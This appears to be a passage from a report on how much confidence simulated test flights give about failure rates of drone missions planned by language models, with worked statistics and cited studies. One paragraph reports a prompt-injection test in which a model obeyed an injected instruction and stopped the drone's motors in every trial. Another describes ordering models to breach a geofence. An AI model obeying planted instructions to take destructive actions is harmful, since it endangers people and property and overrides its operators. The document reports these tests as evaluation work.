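An authority deciding whether an operator's checks are good enough will want to know how often the drone would still fail. A long series of simulated flights in which nothing went wrong can show how high the failure rate is likely to be at most, but only in the simulator and for similar flights.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 flights, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The times below assume SaFUZZ's average of 80 seconds per test on one computer.

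| Clean flights | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 40 minutes |
| 110 | 2.7% | 2.4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 6.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.8 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 28 days |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 flights.

The rule also assumes the test oracle catches every failure. If it misses a quarter of them, as AeroEval's judge did in a small test, the bound rises to 4/*n*. If the oracle never checks for a fault, such as the wrong hover times in DroneServer's simulated flights, no number of flights will reveal it.

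### Why repeated flights count for less

Ramos Silva and Burke also ran 110 simulated trials in which they ordered a model to fly the drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its geofence. The drone never left the permitted area, which would give an upper bound of 2.7% on the breach rate if the trials were independent.

But all 110 trials used the same order, which eleven models each received five times with ArduPilot and five times with PX4. The model refused in 48 trials, so those did not test the geofence. The geofence blocked the other 62 attempts, but the target was 50 kilometres away, and a geofence that wrongly allowed targets 1 metre outside the boundary would have blocked it too. As evidence about other orders, the experiment is a sample of one, and one clean result gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

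Repeats are often only partly related. If flights come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between results within a group is *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent flights. With 100 scenarios flown 100 times each and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 flights are worth only 198, and the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.03%. A developer can't estimate the correlation from flights that all passed, so it is safer to count the 100 scenarios, which gives a bound of 3%.

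### Testing a plan or testing its generator

An operator who flies the same saved waypoint list every night needs evidence about that plan. The simulated flights should vary the wind, sensor errors, battery condition and timing of interruptions as they would in service. The evidence applies only within the tested range. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool that calculates lower bounds on the probability that a system meets its requirements, includes a drone example with explicit limits, such as a crosswind of at most 5 metres per second and a GNSS error of at most 1.5 metres. An operator could use the wind limit as a launch rule.

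If a language model writes a new plan every night, the operator needs evidence about the generator, which includes the model, its prompt and its settings. Each simulated flight should use a new plan, written for a new request that is typical of the ones the operator will make.

Suppose 1% of the generated plans always fail and the rest never do. If the developer generates ten plans and simulates each one 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that all 10,000 flights will be clean, because the ten plans probably include no bad ones. If the developer generates 10,000 plans and simulates each one once, about 100 flights will fail.

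Changing the language model that generates the missions can make earlier simulated flights useless as evidence. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated missions, the input contained an injected instruction meant to trigger a destructive command. xAI's Grok 4.20 stopped the motors in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and refused in all ten with it on. A provider can also withdraw a model, as happened during Ramos Silva and Burke's study. They recommend including at least one locally hosted model in any benchmark meant for repeated use.

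### The limit on simulated evidence

Even a well-chosen sample measures failures only in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly sets the ground in the warehouse mission at sea level, the faulty plan can pass 10,000 simulated flights and still fly into the wall on its first real one.

When a real flight fails, its simulated counterpart either fails too or passes. The real failure rate is therefore

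P(fails in both) + P(passes in simulation but fails in reality)

Flights that fail in both can't be more common than flights that fail in simulation, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(passes in simulation but fails in reality)

More simulated flights reduce only the bound on the first term. Bounding the second requires flying a sample of the missions both in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also calls for checking simulated evaluations against paired real outcomes.

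Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean simulated flights and 30 real flights that all had the same result as their simulated counterparts. The simulated failure rate is then at most 0.03%, and the rate at which real and simulated results differ is at most 9.5%, so the real failure rate could still be almost 10%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and the combined confidence is at least 90%. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) adds two error probabilities in the same way.

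The developer can raise the combined confidence to 95% by allowing a 4.5% chance of error for the paired flights and only 0.5% for the simulated ones. The limit is then 9.87%. Running a million simulated flights instead of 10,000 would lower it only to 9.82%.

In this example, the simulator adds nothing to the evidence from the real flights. If every simulated flight passed and all 30 pairs agreed, then all 30 real flights passed too, and those alone show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 real flights without a failure, with or without the simulator. Robot experiments are usually much smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robots handling objects are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Even if every trial succeeded, the limit would be 26% after 10 trials and 5% after 60.

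### How closely simulated and real drone flights match

Several groups have compared simulated and real drone flights, but most measured differences in the flight path rather than counting missions that passed in simulation and failed outdoors. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes running the same test in simulation, on the physical flight controller and in the field, then correlating the traces to measure the simulation-to-reality gap. It doesn't report a measured correlation.

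*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.652 between simulated and real position errors for a quadcopter flying circles with a 1-metre radius at three speeds. *Crazyflow* (2026) compared several simulators with real flights, in which one drone flew each of four paths five times. Crazyflow's simulated positions were closer to the real ones than the other simulators' on every path. Neither study used a language model. The Crazyflow comparison helps a developer choose a simulator but doesn't show how often a mission that passes in simulation would fail in real flight.

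*FlightDiffusion* (2025) instead reports success rates for a system that plans flights with a video-generating model. The system flew nine manoeuvres 20 times each in Gazebo and in reality, and on average succeeded in 62.8% of simulated flights and 61.7% of real ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the simulation is highly valid, but with these averages, anywhere from about 1% to 38% of flights could pass in simulation and fail in reality.

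Measured differences between simulated and real flight paths can still be used to make a rehearsal stricter. In the original *AirSim* (2017) paper, which predates language-model planning, the simulated and real tracks were up to 1.47 metres apart on a circle and 0.65 metres apart on a square. An operator with similar measurements could reject any simulated flight that passes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies this idea more generally by measuring the gap and then testing the controller in a simulation that includes it as uncertainty. The operator would still need enough real flights to know that the gap rarely exceeds the chosen margin.

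### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of paired trials to correct the average from a large number of simulated ones:

estimated real average = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose 90% of 2,000 simulated missions succeed. The operator also flies 50 missions both ways, and 46 succeed in simulation but only 41 in reality. The simulator is too optimistic by 10 percentage points on those missions, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The method also calculates a confidence interval, which is narrow only if the simulator's errors are consistent.

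In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm, not on drones or generated flight plans. The arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them in the right place. The table gives the results for 60 paired trials.

| Test | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
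|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| More general program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Same general program, the three easier positions | About −0.05 | None |

A 25% saving means that 60 paired trials were as informative as about 80 real ones. In the first test, each trial was one object tried from five positions, so the 60 trials took 300 real attempts. The group tried up to 50,000 extra simulations, but the main method's intervals had stopped getting noticeably narrower by 5,000.

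Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method called control variates, which gives the simulated results more weight when they predict the real ones well. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance of the estimated average is still

(1 − ρ²) × Var(*F*) / *n*

where *F* is the real measurement, *n* is the number of paired trials and ρ is the correlation. For a self-driving car's closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 paired trials did the work of 807 real ones. For a four-legged robot, it was only 0.07, and the simulator saved almost nothing.

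By this formula, the quadcopter's correlation of 0.652 would make 30 paired flights worth at most 52 real ones for estimating its average position error. Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates can give confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few real trials.

Neither method helps much with rare failures. If 9.5% of missions passed in simulation but failed in reality, 30 random pairs would still have a 5% chance of showing no disagreement. Any method with 95% confidence must therefore allow for a failure rate that high even when all 30 pairs agree. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on average performance may not fully capture safety-critical problems. These methods are more useful for estimating averages, such as clearance from obstacles or energy use.

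### Using the rehearsal as a filter

An operator could reply that a rehearsal is worth doing if it filters out bad plans, even if it doesn't prove the drone safe.

This is a good argument, and it can be tested. Suppose an operator flies 100 generated plans under supervision at a safe test site, and six fail. If the rehearsal had rejected exactly those six, all 94 plans that passed it would have flown cleanly. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 11.5% for all generated plans but 3.1% for plans that pass the rehearsal. The simulator helps here because it correctly predicted real failures, whereas the earlier example had none to predict.

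Rehearsing a plan in simulation can't prevent failures that have nothing to do with the plan. Suppose 2% of plans are bad, the rehearsal misses 10% of them, and other causes, such as worn motors, cause 0.1% of flights to fail. The rehearsal cuts the failure rate from about 2.1% to 0.3%. If it missed only 1% of the bad plans, the rate would still be 0.12%, mostly from the other causes.

### How much failsafes and empty sites help

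A failed mission often harms nobody, because a failsafe can land the drone or there may be no one underneath. Suppose the solar company can show only that its missions fail at most 10% of the time. If the failsafes fail in 5% of those cases, and an uncontrolled crash has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone at the nearly empty site, the risk is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005

or one death in 2 million flights. With half-hour flights, that is one death per million flight hours, right at the limit of SORA's target for people on the ground. An operator at a nearly empty site can therefore tolerate a much higher mission failure rate than one flying over a town.

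The company would still need evidence for the other two numbers. To show that the failsafes fail at most 5% of the time, it would need 59 clean activations across realistic failures. Simulated activations have the same limits as simulated flights.

The calculation also underestimates the risk when the same fault ends the mission and prevents a return home, as the compass error did at Wallsend. If a fifth of the company's mission failures were like this, and the failsafes still failed in 5% of the others, they would fail in 24% of all mission failures, and the risk would be almost five times the target. Testing one failsafe doesn't show that another works. DroneServer's geofence held in simulation, but its battery-unit error could have disabled the low-battery return.

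Even if nobody is at risk, a 10% failure rate could mean 36 failed inspections a year, some of them with a lost drone. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need about 300 clean real flights, or ten months of supervised nightly inspections. Each flight would also count as a paired flight if the company kept both traces. Reaching 0.1% would take more than eight years at one site. Ten similar sites could complete the same number of flights in ten months, but the company would have to show that their conditions were similar enough to combine the results. A new language model or prompt could also mean restarting much of the count.
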